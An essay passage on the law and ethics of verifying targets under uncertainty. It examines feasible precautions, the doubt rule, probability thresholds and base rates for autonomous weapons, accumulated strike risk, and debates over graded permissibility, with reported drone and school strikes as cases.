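The definition of "feasible" seems to let a commander reduce his duties by choosing limited equipment. Suppose he sends a drone with a poor camera and no radio link. Once it is in the air, nobody can look more closely at the target vehicle or get a picture from the drone. If attackers must take only the precautions that are practicable in the circumstances, he appears to have to take almost none. The duty to cancel an attack is also unlikely to constrain him, because he will not learn of anything that would trigger it.

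The excuse fails because it considers only what was feasible after launch. The duty to verify applies to people who plan attacks, from the start of planning. If a drone with a better camera was ready in the same hangar, the commander could practicably have used it to verify the target. Feasibility depends partly on which weapons were available, including those he could have sent but didn't.

The duty to choose means and methods supports the same answer, because it requires the commander to consider the risk to civilians when he picks the weapon. This rule covers incidental harm, such as injuries to people in nearby houses. It arguably doesn't cover the driver of a grain lorry misidentified as a launcher, because he is the target and his death isn't incidental in the usual sense. That gap doesn't help the commander much, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target covers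 the driver, and that duty already includes picking a weapon that can identify it.

Sari argues that nobody can fully discharge the duty to choose means until the weapon has found a specific target. The commander can't rely on this to claim that the rule doesn't yet apply at launch, because he already knows the type of target, the area and whether people live there, which is enough to compare two cameras. Launch is also his last chance to compare them, since he can't swap weapons in mid-flight.

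If poor equipment were an excuse, attackers could reduce their duties by buying worse equipment. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing instead required commanders to organise their intelligence and use the technical means they had.

The rule on means requires only feasible precautions, so a commander whose army has no better drone does not break it by failing to send one. Another commander may have a better drone that needs a radio link, but be fighting where jamming cuts every link. The jamming is then a real military consideration in favour of sending a weapon that works without a link. He can still partly make up for the lost ability to check targets by searching a smaller area for a shorter time, or by limiting the weapon to targets that don't resemble anything civilian. If too much doubt remains even then, he must not attack.

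### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a drone missed a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The strike shows how the four parts of verification can fall to different agents, and that dividing them may do little to help the victims. The original account is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, in the New York Times.

Parts of that account are disputed or rest on one side's word. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic examiners supplied the evidence that the drone was autonomous, and according to Outlook India, Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The officers first suspected autonomy because the drones carried Nvidia minicomputers and no antennas. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* rightly calls the missing antennas only one indication,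 since a drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no radio link either. The stronger evidence is the unencrypted module, which investigators said held terrain images and code listing the types of object the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs, but that does not show what the computer was doing.

Accounts of what the software was searching for also differ. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, a Romanian report that relays another Times article, says investigators found that the modules could recognise a range of targets, including petrol stations. The reported number of deaths also changed from the two given in the first reports.

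If the main account is right, people chose the place and the software picked out an object at the station that matched its training. If the software was only finding the station that the operators had assigned, people had already picked out the target and the software only confirmed it. The current draft text from the Geneva talks, which Sari analyses, makes much the same distinction as the American directive. It would not call a weapon autonomous if the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

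In either case, people seem to have made the legal characterisation by choosing the station and the list of objects, and this is the hardest part of the attack to defend. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It can become a military objective if, for example, it fuels the enemy's army, but the attacker has to establish that for the particular station. Kramer reports that Russia has used its autonomous drones in the city against pumps and propane tanks as well as recruitment centres, and that it is not clear why it chose these targets for the tests. If the station was civilian, the attack was unlawful even if the software picked out the right tank.

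According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below. The three victims were not at the propane tanks or mistaken for a target, so better recognition of the tanks would not have saved them. The duty that bears most directly on their deaths is the choice of means and methods, because somebody decided to send an experimental drone that nobody could recall on a route past an apartment building.

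## How certain an attacker must be

A crew that has made every practicable check may still not know what is under the cover. Article 57 governs how thoroughly attackers must check. Two other provisions of Additional Protocol I, known together as the doubt rule, govern what they may do if they are still unsure.

### The doubt rule

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. Article 52(3) applies to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using one to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

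The wording of Article 52(3) doesn't quite fit the vehicle on the village road, because it covers doubt about how an object is being used, while the crew doubts whether the vehicle is a lorry at all. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects that the article doesn't mention. Article 50(1) protects the driver in any case.

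Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Read literally, they apply it whenever there is any doubt, so crews could almost never attack a half-hidden vehicle. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. The conference that drafted the treaty did not adopt two more precise proposals. Australia wanted the presumption to last until the person's status was otherwise established, and Belgium and Britain wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

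Speculation clearly does not justify an attack, but there is little agreement on how much more certainty an attacker needs. Under the British manual, only "substantial doubt" triggers the presumption of civilian status, and even then the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A manual on air and missile warfare sets the threshold at the amount of doubt that would cause a reasonable attacker to hold fire. That standard is hard to dispute, but an engineer cannot program it without knowing how much doubt that is.

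The United States has not joined the Protocol. The 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. Since the manual's July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) argues that commanders probably need the same evidence as before, since they always needed some evidence that a target was military. The presumption may still affect how commanders think, because they now have to find reasons to lift a protection.

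Many of the lawyers who have to apply the revision disagree with Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the Department of Defense, who said it provided greater clarity. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who has advised on targets objects that doubt almost always exists, and that advisers must now invoke the presumption without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes it. The Manual lists relevant circumstances, including the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage. But as Voss points out, it gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

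### One threshold or many

Schmitt and Schauss think that the certainty an attacker needs varies with the circumstances and that no single level should be fixed. Military lawyers already accept that it varies. The ICRC has written that the standard must reflect the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm that an error would cause. Schmitt and Schauss also argue by analogy with proportionality, where a larger military advantage can justify more incidental harm. In the same way, an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. A strike that would disrupt the enemy's command during a battle might be lawful despite a significant chance of error, while the same chance of error could rule out a strike on a low-ranking fighter.

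They dislike the American term "positive identification" for the same reason. The word "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty, although US forces define the term as "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but it did so as a policy, not as an interpretation of the law.

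The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn also lets the standard vary, but in steps borrowed from American constitutional law, under which the police need stronger evidence for more intrusive searches. Soldiers would need only reasonable suspicion to attack a presumptive enemy target, such as military equipment. They would need probable cause to attack an object in normal civilian use, and a preponderance of evidence to attack a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting. For unconventional targets outside active hostilities, he proposes something like clear and convincing proof.

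Corn's steps are easy to teach, but they don't help much on the village road. The crew needs only reasonable suspicion if the vehicle is military equipment but probable cause if it is a lorry, so they can't choose a standard without first knowing what the vehicle is.

The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that anyone who attacks a person must at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be weighty enough to justify the belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the danger of sparing the target falls, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is worse than letting one die. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, he must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before he attacks. If they seem about to attack roughly as many people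 as he would kill, reasonable confidence is enough. If they threaten substantially more people, he needs only the minimum of reasonable belief.

Schmitt and Schauss criticise Haque for bringing outside ideas into the law. But their own method requires someone to decide how bad a mistaken killing is compared with a lost military advantage, and the law gives no figure for that either.

Haque's condition about the weight of evidence matters because a record can clearly indicate a military target and still be unreliable. On 28 February 2026, a US missile destroyed a girls' school next to a Revolutionary Guard facility in Minab, Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 180. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, relaying a CNN report, the target records were years out of date, and senior commanders approved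 some strikes despite warnings in the system. Satellite images had shown a fence between the school and the base since 2016. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. If the account is right, the intelligence wasn't weighty enough for anyone to form a belief about the building, however clearly the old record classified it.

### A threshold from two costs

Decision theory gives a simple way to calculate a threshold. Suppose the crew has to choose now between striking the vehicle and letting it go. Let p be the probability that it is a launcher, C the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of a missed target. If they strike, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If they hold fire, they lose a real target with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. Striking has the lower expected cost if

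(1 − p)C < pM

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + M), and therefore

p > C / (C + M)

If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed launcher, then C = 20, M = 1 and the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. Only the ratio matters, so C = 200 and M = 10 give the same answer. Conversely, anyone who sets a threshold of 0.8 is treating a wrongful strike as four times as bad as a missed target, and a threshold of 0.99 treats it as 99 times as bad.

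Schmitt and Schauss's own formula turns out to be nearly the same rule. They hold that a strike is lawful, as far as the risk of misidentification goes, if

VDE · PDE > VUH · PUH

The left side is the value of the desired effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it (PDE), and the right side is the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability (PUH). PDE is the product of the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the strike destroys what it hits, and the strength of the tie between that destruction and the desired effect. PUH is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the strike destroys what it hits. If the warhead would destroy a lorry as surely as a launcher, the chance of destruction is the same on both sides and cancels. This leaves the threshold above, where C is the value of the unintended harm and M is the value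 of the desired effect multiplied by the strength of its tie to the destruction.

That last factor can raise the threshold. If the enemy can replace the launcher within the hour, destroying it may achieve only half the intended effect. M then falls to 0.5, and the crew needs a probability of about 0.98. The formula doesn't include people in nearby houses, whom the crew must consider separately under the rule of proportionality.

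Passing the threshold also doesn't mean the crew should strike at once, because they may be able to look again or ask someone with a better view. Suppose p is 0.96. Striking has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, slightly less than the 0.96 for letting the vehicle go. But if a five-second look would settle the question with a 5% chance that the target escapes, the expected loss from looking is only 0.96 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

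### Setting the level before launch

A human commander can apply a vague standard of certainty, but software needs a numerical threshold. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that armed forces using AI will have to define the exact level of confidence below which a case counts as doubtful. He gives 80% as an example and allows the level to vary with the situation, the target and the expected harm to bystanders. He adds that it can never fall below 50%, because the attacker would then be more uncertain than certain.

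Schmitt and Schauss's formula has no such limit. Suppose that rockets are falling on the town and the crew rates the harm of missing the launcher at 80, four times the harm of a wrongful strike. The threshold drops to 20%, and the crew could strike a vehicle that is probably a grain lorry. Schmitt and Schauss exclude speculation, but a 20% chance based on good data isn't speculation. Haque's and Vestner's minimums would both forbid the strike. They seem right, since the presumption of civilian status would mean very little if an attacker could kill someone who was more likely than not a civilian.

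Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a way for states to agree on how much risk to tolerate. They adapt a method from climate research to estimate how likely an autonomous weapon is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. They enter both in a matrix with five levels of severity, from minimal to major, and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Each box is rated as negligible, low, high or extreme risk. Regulators could use the ratings to decide whether to ban, restrict or allow a weapon.

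The matrix is too coarse for decisions about single strikes. If regulators classed the death of a lorry driver as "serious" harm, a 19% chance of it would rate as negligible and a 21% chance as high. Even in the top severity class, a 19% chance would rate only as low. With C = 20 and M = 1, by contrast, the crew may accept a chance of error of just under 5%. However, Blanchard and colleagues intend the matrix for regulating weapons, call it a starting point, and mention continuous scales as an alternative.

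Their most useful idea is to treat an estimate of likelihood that rests on weak knowledge like an estimate from the next band up that rests on strong knowledge. A weapon with a low error rate over a handful of trials would then not get the same rating as one with the same error rate over thousands. They also suggest adjusting the limits to what the international community will accept, by weighing the damage to legal principles against the importance of using the weapon. They decline to put numbers on the principles because states have not agreed on any numbers and people could see them as arbitrary.

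### Where the probability comes from

So far, p has been a given. In practice, it depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is how common launchers are in the area. Suppose the weapon's detector flags 90% of launchers and mistakenly flags 10% of lorries. The table shows the results for 1,000 heavy vehicles if 20% are launchers, and if only 2% are.

| | 20% are launchers | 2% are launchers |
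|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 200 | 20 |
| Lorries | 800 | 980 |
| Launchers flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Lorries flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher | 180/260 ≈ 0.69 | 18/116 ≈ 0.16 |

Neither result is close to 0.95. At 0.69, the crew could justify a strike only if they thought a wrongful strike was less than 2.25 times as bad as missing a launcher. At 0.16, missing the launcher would have to be more than five times as bad as killing the driver. To reach 0.95 while flagging 90% of launchers, the detector could flag only about one lorry in 90 in the first area and fewer than one in 1,000 in the second.

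A confidence score can therefore be accurate in one place and badly wrong in another. Suppose the developers tested the detector on equal numbers of launchers and lorries. A flagged vehicle was a launcher 90% of the time, so they programmed the screen to show "90%". The score was calibrated there, meaning it matched how often the detector was right. On a road where 2% of heavy vehicles are launchers, the screen still shows 90%, but about five out of six flagged vehicles are lorries. The detector is as good as before at telling the two apart, but the road has many more lorries for each launcher than the test did.

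The crew can correct for this if they know the local base rate. They multiply the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by nine, because the detector is nine times as likely to flag a launcher as a lorry. But the base rate is an intelligence estimate, which can change within an hour if the enemy moves its launchers or refugees take to the road in lorries. The detector's error rates can change too, and if local farmers cover their loads with tarpaulins, it might flag 20% of lorries instead of 10%. Even where a fifth of the vehicles are launchers, the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher would then fall from 0.69 to about 0.53.

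Good intelligence can also raise the base rate. If rockets have just come from this road and half of the heavy vehicles on it are probably launchers, a flagged vehicle does have a 0.9 probability of being a launcher. The crew must not then count the rocket fire as further evidence, because the base rate already reflects it.

Another look helps if it is independent of the first. In the area where 20% are launchers, two independent flags would raise the probability to about 0.95, just enough to meet the threshold. Where only 2% are launchers, they would raise it to about 0.62. But a second pass by the same camera over the same half-covered vehicle isn't independent. If the detector mistook a lorry's cab and wheels for a launcher's the first time, it will probably do so again. A photograph of the uncovered side would be much more useful.

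### The accumulation problem

Suppose the crew does find targets above the threshold and attacks ten vehicles, each with an independent 97% chance of being a launcher. The chance that all ten are launchers is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance that at least one strike is wrongful.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used this kind of result against moral absolutism in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). An absolutist holds that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit. Since nobody is ever completely certain who is innocent, the absolutist needs a threshold for killing, such as 95% certainty that the person is not innocent. In their example, two skiers who may or may not be innocent are about to set off avalanches, and a bystander can save the people below only by shooting the skiers. He may be sure enough of each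 skier's guilt to shoot, but not sure enough that both are guilty. He is then allowed to shoot each skier, but not to shoot both. If the threshold is 95% and he is 97% certain about each skier, he is only about 94% certain that both are guilty (0.97 × 0.97).

An absolutist can reply that he should judge each attack separately, because each driver faces a 3% risk, not 26%. This is plausible if ten crews make separate decisions about ten strangers, but much less so if a commander activates one weapon that can strike ten times. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must assess at activation all the strikes that could follow, so he is making a single decision with a 26% chance of at least one wrongful strike, even if he writes ten orders instead of one.

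He could instead limit the risk of the whole series. For a 95% chance of no wrongful strike, the crew would need to be about 99.5% certain in each of ten attacks, or about 99.95% certain in each of 100. But then an enemy could gain protection by fielding more launchers. It is also unclear whether the series should cover one mission, a brigade's attacks over a month or the whole war. And if the crew learns that the first nine vehicles were launchers, the tenth attack carries a risk of only 3%, so a limit on the whole series is of little help in deciding whether to make that attack.

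The 26% also depends on the errors being independent, and ten strikes guided by the same software may well go wrong together. In an extreme case, there is a 97% chance that all ten vehicles are launchers and a 3% chance that all ten are a local type of lorry that matches the target profile. The chance of any wrongful strike then falls to 3%, but a wrongful attack would hit ten drivers. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.3 either way. When errors are shared, the crew has a chance to learn from the first wreck if they can inspect it before the next strike, but they lose that chance if the weapon has no radio link.

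The threshold C/(C + M) avoids the contradiction because it adds up expected losses instead of limiting the chance of doing wrong. With C = 20 and M = 1, striking a vehicle that is 97% likely to be a launcher has an expected loss of 0.6, and letting it go has an expected loss of 0.97. The strike is better by 0.37, and ten such strikes are better by 3.7. By the same reasoning, 1,000 such strikes would be approved, though about 30 of them would be wrongful. A commander can't defend the whole campaign by saying that a mistake was unlikely, even if that defends each strike. Before launch, the commander should therefore estimate how many wrongful strikes to expect from the whole mission and be ready to defend that number.

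### What the numbers leave out

C and M are the least certain parts of the calculation. Schmitt and Schauss say it is impossible to express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, and they offer their formula only as a way of thinking. Voss says that in practice commanders weigh the two by intuition and experience. But anyone who sets a threshold for a machine still has to compare them, because every threshold implies a ratio between C and M. Stating that ratio openly is better than leaving it hidden in a software setting, because others can then object to it.

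The main argument for balancing is an analogy with proportionality, but that rule concerns people whom the attacker expects to harm without attacking them. The rule against attacking civilians doesn't weigh harm against military advantage. If the crew knew that the vehicle was a grain lorry, no military advantage would make it a lawful target. It would be strange if a small chance that it is a launcher, together with a large enough advantage, could remove almost all of the driver's protection. Schmitt and Schauss can fairly answer that a crew in doubt has to weigh the two errors somehow. A minimum level of certainty like Haque's lets the crew do so only once the evidence clearly favours the view that the target is lawful.

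Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. One strike near each of ten villages can have the same expected harm as ten strikes near one village, but in the second case the same drivers run the risk each time. A driver who is exposed to a 3% risk ten times has about a 26% chance of being struck by mistake, so the reply that nobody faces more than 3% no longer holds. The formula also covers only doubt about facts, such as what is under the tarpaulin. A crew that knows all the facts may still doubt whether the strike is right.

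## Whether permission comes in degrees

Suppose the crew learns for certain that the vehicle on the village road is a rocket launcher and that a farm worker is standing beside it. Even when they know every relevant fact, they may still disagree. One operator thinks the strike is permitted, another thinks it is forbidden, and a third says it is "more or less all right". The third answer makes literal sense only if permission comes in degrees.

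The standard scheme in ethics and law does not allow for degrees of permission. It has three categories, obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and each can define the others. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. If the target of an attack turns out to be an ambulance, breaking off is obligatory and continuing is forbidden. Attacking an enemy warship on the open sea is usually permitted but not obligatory. Philosophers who believe in graded permissibility think this scheme is too simple and that one act can be more permissible than another.

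### Four meanings of "grey"

People call a strike "grey" for at least four reasons, which they often confuse. Two of these are that the crew may not know a fact, such as what is under the cover, or may find it hard to check. In both cases the vehicle is still either a launcher or a lorry, and the crew's uncertainty doesn't make it partly one and partly the other.

The moral boundary itself may be vague. The whole crew may agree that destroying the launcher would justify endangering one farm worker but not killing a thousand people, yet be unable to name the number at which the answer changes, even with better photographs.

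Strikes can also differ in how wrong they are. Knowingly bombing a school that has no military use is forbidden whether the school is empty or full, but bombing the full one is far worse.

If software reported all of this as "permissibility 70%", the operator would not know what to do. If the figure is the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, he should look for more evidence. If it measures how close the harm to bystanders comes to the acceptable limit, he should consider a smaller warhead or a different place to strike.

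### A yes or no that rests on degrees

The established view is that an act is either permitted or not, although the reasons for and against it vary in strength. Many philosophers take this picture from W. D. Ross, who wrote in the early twentieth century. Ross thought that several duties can bear on one act, including duties to keep promises, to help people and not to harm them. Whether the act is permitted depends on whether the duties for or against it weigh more.

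A yes-or-no property can reasonably be derived from a graded one. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, defends such derivations with the example of a long-jump competition, where the length of a jump is a matter of degree but each competitor either wins or does not.

Martin Peterson, the leading defender of degrees of rightness, objects that the established yes-or-no view creates "deontic leaps", in which a tiny change in the reasons turns a wrong act into a right one. For example, a strike that kills one bystander might be permitted if it saves 20 townspeople but forbidden if it saves 19, which seems strange because the two strikes are almost the same. *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism* (2016) defends the yes-or-no view against this charge. An easy defence is that a verdict can change abruptly even though the things it depends on change gradually. A candidate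 who misses the pass mark by one point fails, but nobody infers that she knows much less than one who just passed. Whether this defence works for killing depends on how much worse a strike just over the line is than one just within it.

### How wrong an act can be

Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, accepts that simple wrongness has no degrees but argues that acts differ in how seriously wrong they are. Murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car, which is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch. A more serious wrong calls for more guilt and, other things equal, more blame and possibly more punishment. Hurka compares wrongness to being over six feet tall. A person either is or isn't, but someone who is six feet ten exceeds that height by much more than someone who is six feet one.

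He then considers two ways to measure seriousness. The "absolute strength" view counts only the duty that the act violates. The "gap" view subtracts the strength of any weaker duty that the act fulfils. For failures to help, the gap view seems right. If you ought to save ten people from drowning but save only six because you want to catch the start of a television show, it would be unfair to treat you as if you had saved nobody.

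Killing is harder to measure in this way. If a surgeon kills a man and uses his organs to save five patients, the five survivors seem to reduce the wrong only a little. They do seem to reduce it, since killing him to save only two would be worse. Hurka therefore proposes a mixed view that gives some weight to both measures. The table applies his numbers to a strike that kills one bystander, assuming that the strike would be permitted if it saved at least 20 people and that the two measures count equally. The unit is one life that a person wrongly fails to save.

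| People saved by the strike | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 20 | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The figure of 20 is only an illustration, and it may be too high for a bystander. The surgeon uses his victim as a means, but the crew would kill the farm worker as a side effect, and many philosophers consider that easier to justify.

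On the gap view, a crew that strikes when only 19 people will be saved does something barely wrong. On the mixed view, the seriousness of the wrong drops from 10.5 to zero when one more person is saved, so Peterson's leap occurs in the seriousness as well as in the verdict. Hurka accepts this. He thinks that crossing the line into wrongdoing matters in itself when the wrong is a killing, but not when it is a failure to do enough good.

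This affects what a crew should do near the line. Suppose the strike would save 19 people, and the crew thinks it equally likely that the true minimum is 18 or 20. If it is 18, the duty to save the townspeople is stronger, and holding fire is wrong by 19 − 18 = 1. If it is 20, striking is wrong, by 1 on the gap view and by 10.5 on the mixed view. The expected seriousness of holding fire is therefore 0.5, and that of striking is 0.5 on the gap view and 5.25 on the mixed view. On the gap view, the crew has no reason to prefer either option, while on the mixed view they should clearly hold fire. Hurka draws a similar lesson from a choice between two moral theories, though he admits that not everyone will share the intuitions behind it and that the pure gap view is defensible.

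Some moral rules don't allow for degrees of wrongness. Hurka discusses a duty with its exception built in, such as "never kill an innocent person unless this saves at least 20 lives". A surgeon who kills one to save five and a surgeon who kills one to save two break that rule equally. Engagement software often has rules of this form. It can flag a violation without recording how serious it was, which an investigator will need to know.

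Seth Lazar applies degrees of wrongness to war in *Sparing Civilians* (2015), arguing that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even where killing the soldiers is also wrong. One reason he gives is that someone who kills a civilian usually runs a higher risk of killing a person who has done nothing to lose the right to life, and the higher that risk, the worse the killing. On the village road, a crew that needed to be 95% certain acts wrongly whether it strikes at 90% or at 40%, but on Lazar's reasoning striking at 40% is much worse.

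### From degrees of wrongness to degrees of permission

It is tempting to think that if wrongness comes in degrees, permission must too. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some wrong acts are more wrong than others.
2. So wrongness comes in degrees.
3. An act is permitted if and only if it is not wrong.
4. If a property comes in degrees, so does its absence.
5. So permission comes in degrees.

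Hurka would stop at the second step, because he treats seriousness as a separate property that only wrong acts have. The dispute is partly about words, since many people say "more wrong". The third step is part of the standard scheme.

The fourth step is the weak one, because a property can come in degrees even if its absence does not. A floor can be more or less wet, for example, but a floor with no water on it is just dry. McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, makes the corresponding point about blame. He understands a wrong act as one that merits blame in standard circumstances, and a permitted act as one that does not. Blame can be mild or severe, so wrongness comes in degrees, but permission does not, because all permitted acts equally merit no blame.

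People call one wet towel "drier" than another when it is closer to being dry. "More permissible" can likewise mean "closer to being permitted", but then it compares wrong acts with each other. A strike that is more permissible in this sense may still be forbidden, so a crew that takes the phrase as a kind of approval has misunderstood it.

Among permitted acts, "degrees of permission" is better used to describe how safely an act is permitted. If a bridge has a limit of 40 tonnes, a 5-tonne van and a 39-tonne lorry may both cross, but a small error in the scales could mean that the lorry is over the limit. Similarly, a strike on a warship far from any civilian has a wide margin. A strike permitted only because exactly 20 people will be saved has none, and an overestimate would make it wrong. This margin is useful to know and comes in degrees, but both strikes are equally permitted.

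### Somewhat right and somewhat wrong

Peterson rejects the yes-or-no scheme outright, and his argument doesn't depend on the faulty step. He thinks some acts are neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. His main argument concerns conflicts of duty, such as Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in the Second World War who could either join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Whichever he chose, strong reasons against it remained. Peterson thinks a verdict should reflect every reason that bears on it, so he concludes that each choice is somewhat right and somewhat wrong.

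In Peterson's example, total wellbeing and equality both matter, and neither reduces to the other. One act gives Alice 99 units of wellbeing and Bob 1, which is the highest total. Another gives both nothing, which is perfectly equal. A third gives them 50 and 49, which is nearly the best on both counts. Peterson might call the third act right to degree 0.99 and the other two right to degree 0.5. He also reports surveys in which people graded right and wrong about as readily as they graded colours.

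The surveys show how people talk, and people may talk loosely. The argument from conflict is better, but defenders of the established view can answer it by stating the verdict together with the reasons on the other side. "The strike is permitted, and it will probably kill a farm worker" leaves nothing out. If the crew has another option that doesn't kill him, the risk to him is a reason to choose it.

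Peterson's theory has a further problem as a guide to action. He proposes that a person choosing among partly right acts should choose at random, with probabilities that match the degrees of rightness. If striking is right to degree 0.6 and holding fire to degree 0.4, he would have the crew strike with probability 0.6. Choosing in proportion is a poor policy in simple bets. Suppose someone can bet that a die will show 5 or 6, or that it will show 1 to 4, and wins a dollar if the bet is correct. Always taking the second bet wins 2/3 of a dollar on average, while taking the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time wins only 5/9.

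It would also be hard to explain to the farm worker's family that a random number decided the matter. Peterson exempts judges from random choice because courts should treat like cases alike, and rules of engagement seem to need the same exemption. A gradualist could drop the random choice and tell the crew to take whichever option is most right. But then the degrees would only rank the options, which defenders of yes-or-no permission can also do.

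### Better and worse without permission

In *Morality by degrees* (Norcross 2020), Alastair Norcross defends a scalar version of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. On his view, acts are better or worse than the alternatives, and there is more or less reason to do them, but morality has no fundamental demands or permissions.

One of Norcross's arguments imagines a duty to give a tenth of one's income to the needy. You can persuade Smith to go from 9% to 10%, or Jones, who earns the same, to go from 11% to 12%. Both increases do the same good, so Norcross thinks you should not care which of them you persuade, although only Smith would go from failing the duty to meeting it. A military version would have a legal adviser who can persuade one of two commanders to change a plan. One change would cut the expected civilian deaths from six to five, the most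 the target could justify, and the other would cut them from four to three. Each change saves one life, so if the adviser thinks only of the civilians, she has no reason to prefer the one that makes an unlawful plan lawful.

That is a strong point about what matters to the villagers, but it doesn't show that the line is meaningless. McElwee reports Gerald Lang's reply that the argument proves too much. The persuader would be equally indifferent to whether Smith's gift ended up as good as Jones's or worse, yet Norcross needs facts about better and worse. McElwee adds that a ranking alone omits part of morality, because it doesn't settle which acts deserve anger, guilt and blame. The commander who insists on six deaths deserves a kind of blame that the commander who stays at four does not. *Degrees and Demands*, Mason's reply to Norcross, takes the middle position that morality does make demands,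 but sometimes in degrees.

Norcross keeps the word "permissible" for everyday use, since many people find simple commands easier to follow than a list of reasons. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) explains that a right act is one at least as good as "the appropriate alternative", which the conversation helps to determine. Air force reviewers might compare a strike with what a competent crew usually does, and bereaved families might compare it with not firing. The reviewers could then call the strike right and the families call it wrong, and both could be correct. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that reasonable people could disagree about which alternative is appropriate. The objection is serious in war, where the standard has to be the same for everyone and known before the launch, so it can't depend on who discusses the strike afterwards.

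### A boundary without an edge

Even if permission is a matter of yes or no, its boundary may be blurred. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, gives the example of someone who can rescue either a friend or a group of strangers. Choosing the friend is permitted if the group is small and forbidden if it is very large, but no particular size seems to mark the limit. The rule of proportionality also has a blurred boundary. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh military advantage against civilian harm in the same way, though it expected agreement in extreme cases.

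Philosophers disagree about where such vagueness comes from. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, traces it to morality itself, so that it would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. On this view, there may be nothing further to know about whether a borderline strike is permitted. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the view that there is a sharp line but we cannot know where it lies. A borderline strike is then in fact permitted or forbidden, and the crew is ignorant of a moral fact much as it might be ignorant of what is under the cover.

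The difference between the two views matters less to a crew than it seems, because under either view they cannot find the line by investigating. Wen lists the possible responses when it is vague whether an act is permitted: do it, refrain, choose arbitrarily, or do nothing. The best response usually depends on how clearly the alternative is permitted. If holding fire is clearly permitted, as it is when the launcher endangers nobody, the crew can hold fire and avoid the borderline act with little moral loss. If rockets are falling on the town, holding fire may be borderline wrong too, and the crew then has to compare how serious each possible wrong would be, as in the calculation about 18 and 20 lives.

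Software has to draw a sharp line somewhere in the blurred region. Designers shouldn't mistake that line for the moral boundary, and where holding fire is safe, they should set it well towards the cautious end.

### The bather, the child and the farmhouse

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and could not bring themselves to shoot. Robert Graves, on the Western Front in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, a better shot, who fired. Walzer accepts that the bather was a legitimate target, because a soldier who is neither wounded nor surrendering may be attacked even when he is no immediate threat.

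Graves helped to bring the shot about, so he seems to have thought it permitted, though repellent. The yes-or-no view can describe this well, since it can treat the bather's harmlessness at that moment as a reason to spare him that was not strong enough to create a duty. Norcross would rank the choices by what followed from each, including what the German would do when he returned to his trench. That ranking may be correct about outcomes, but it gives almost no weight to the man's nakedness, which is what stopped Graves.

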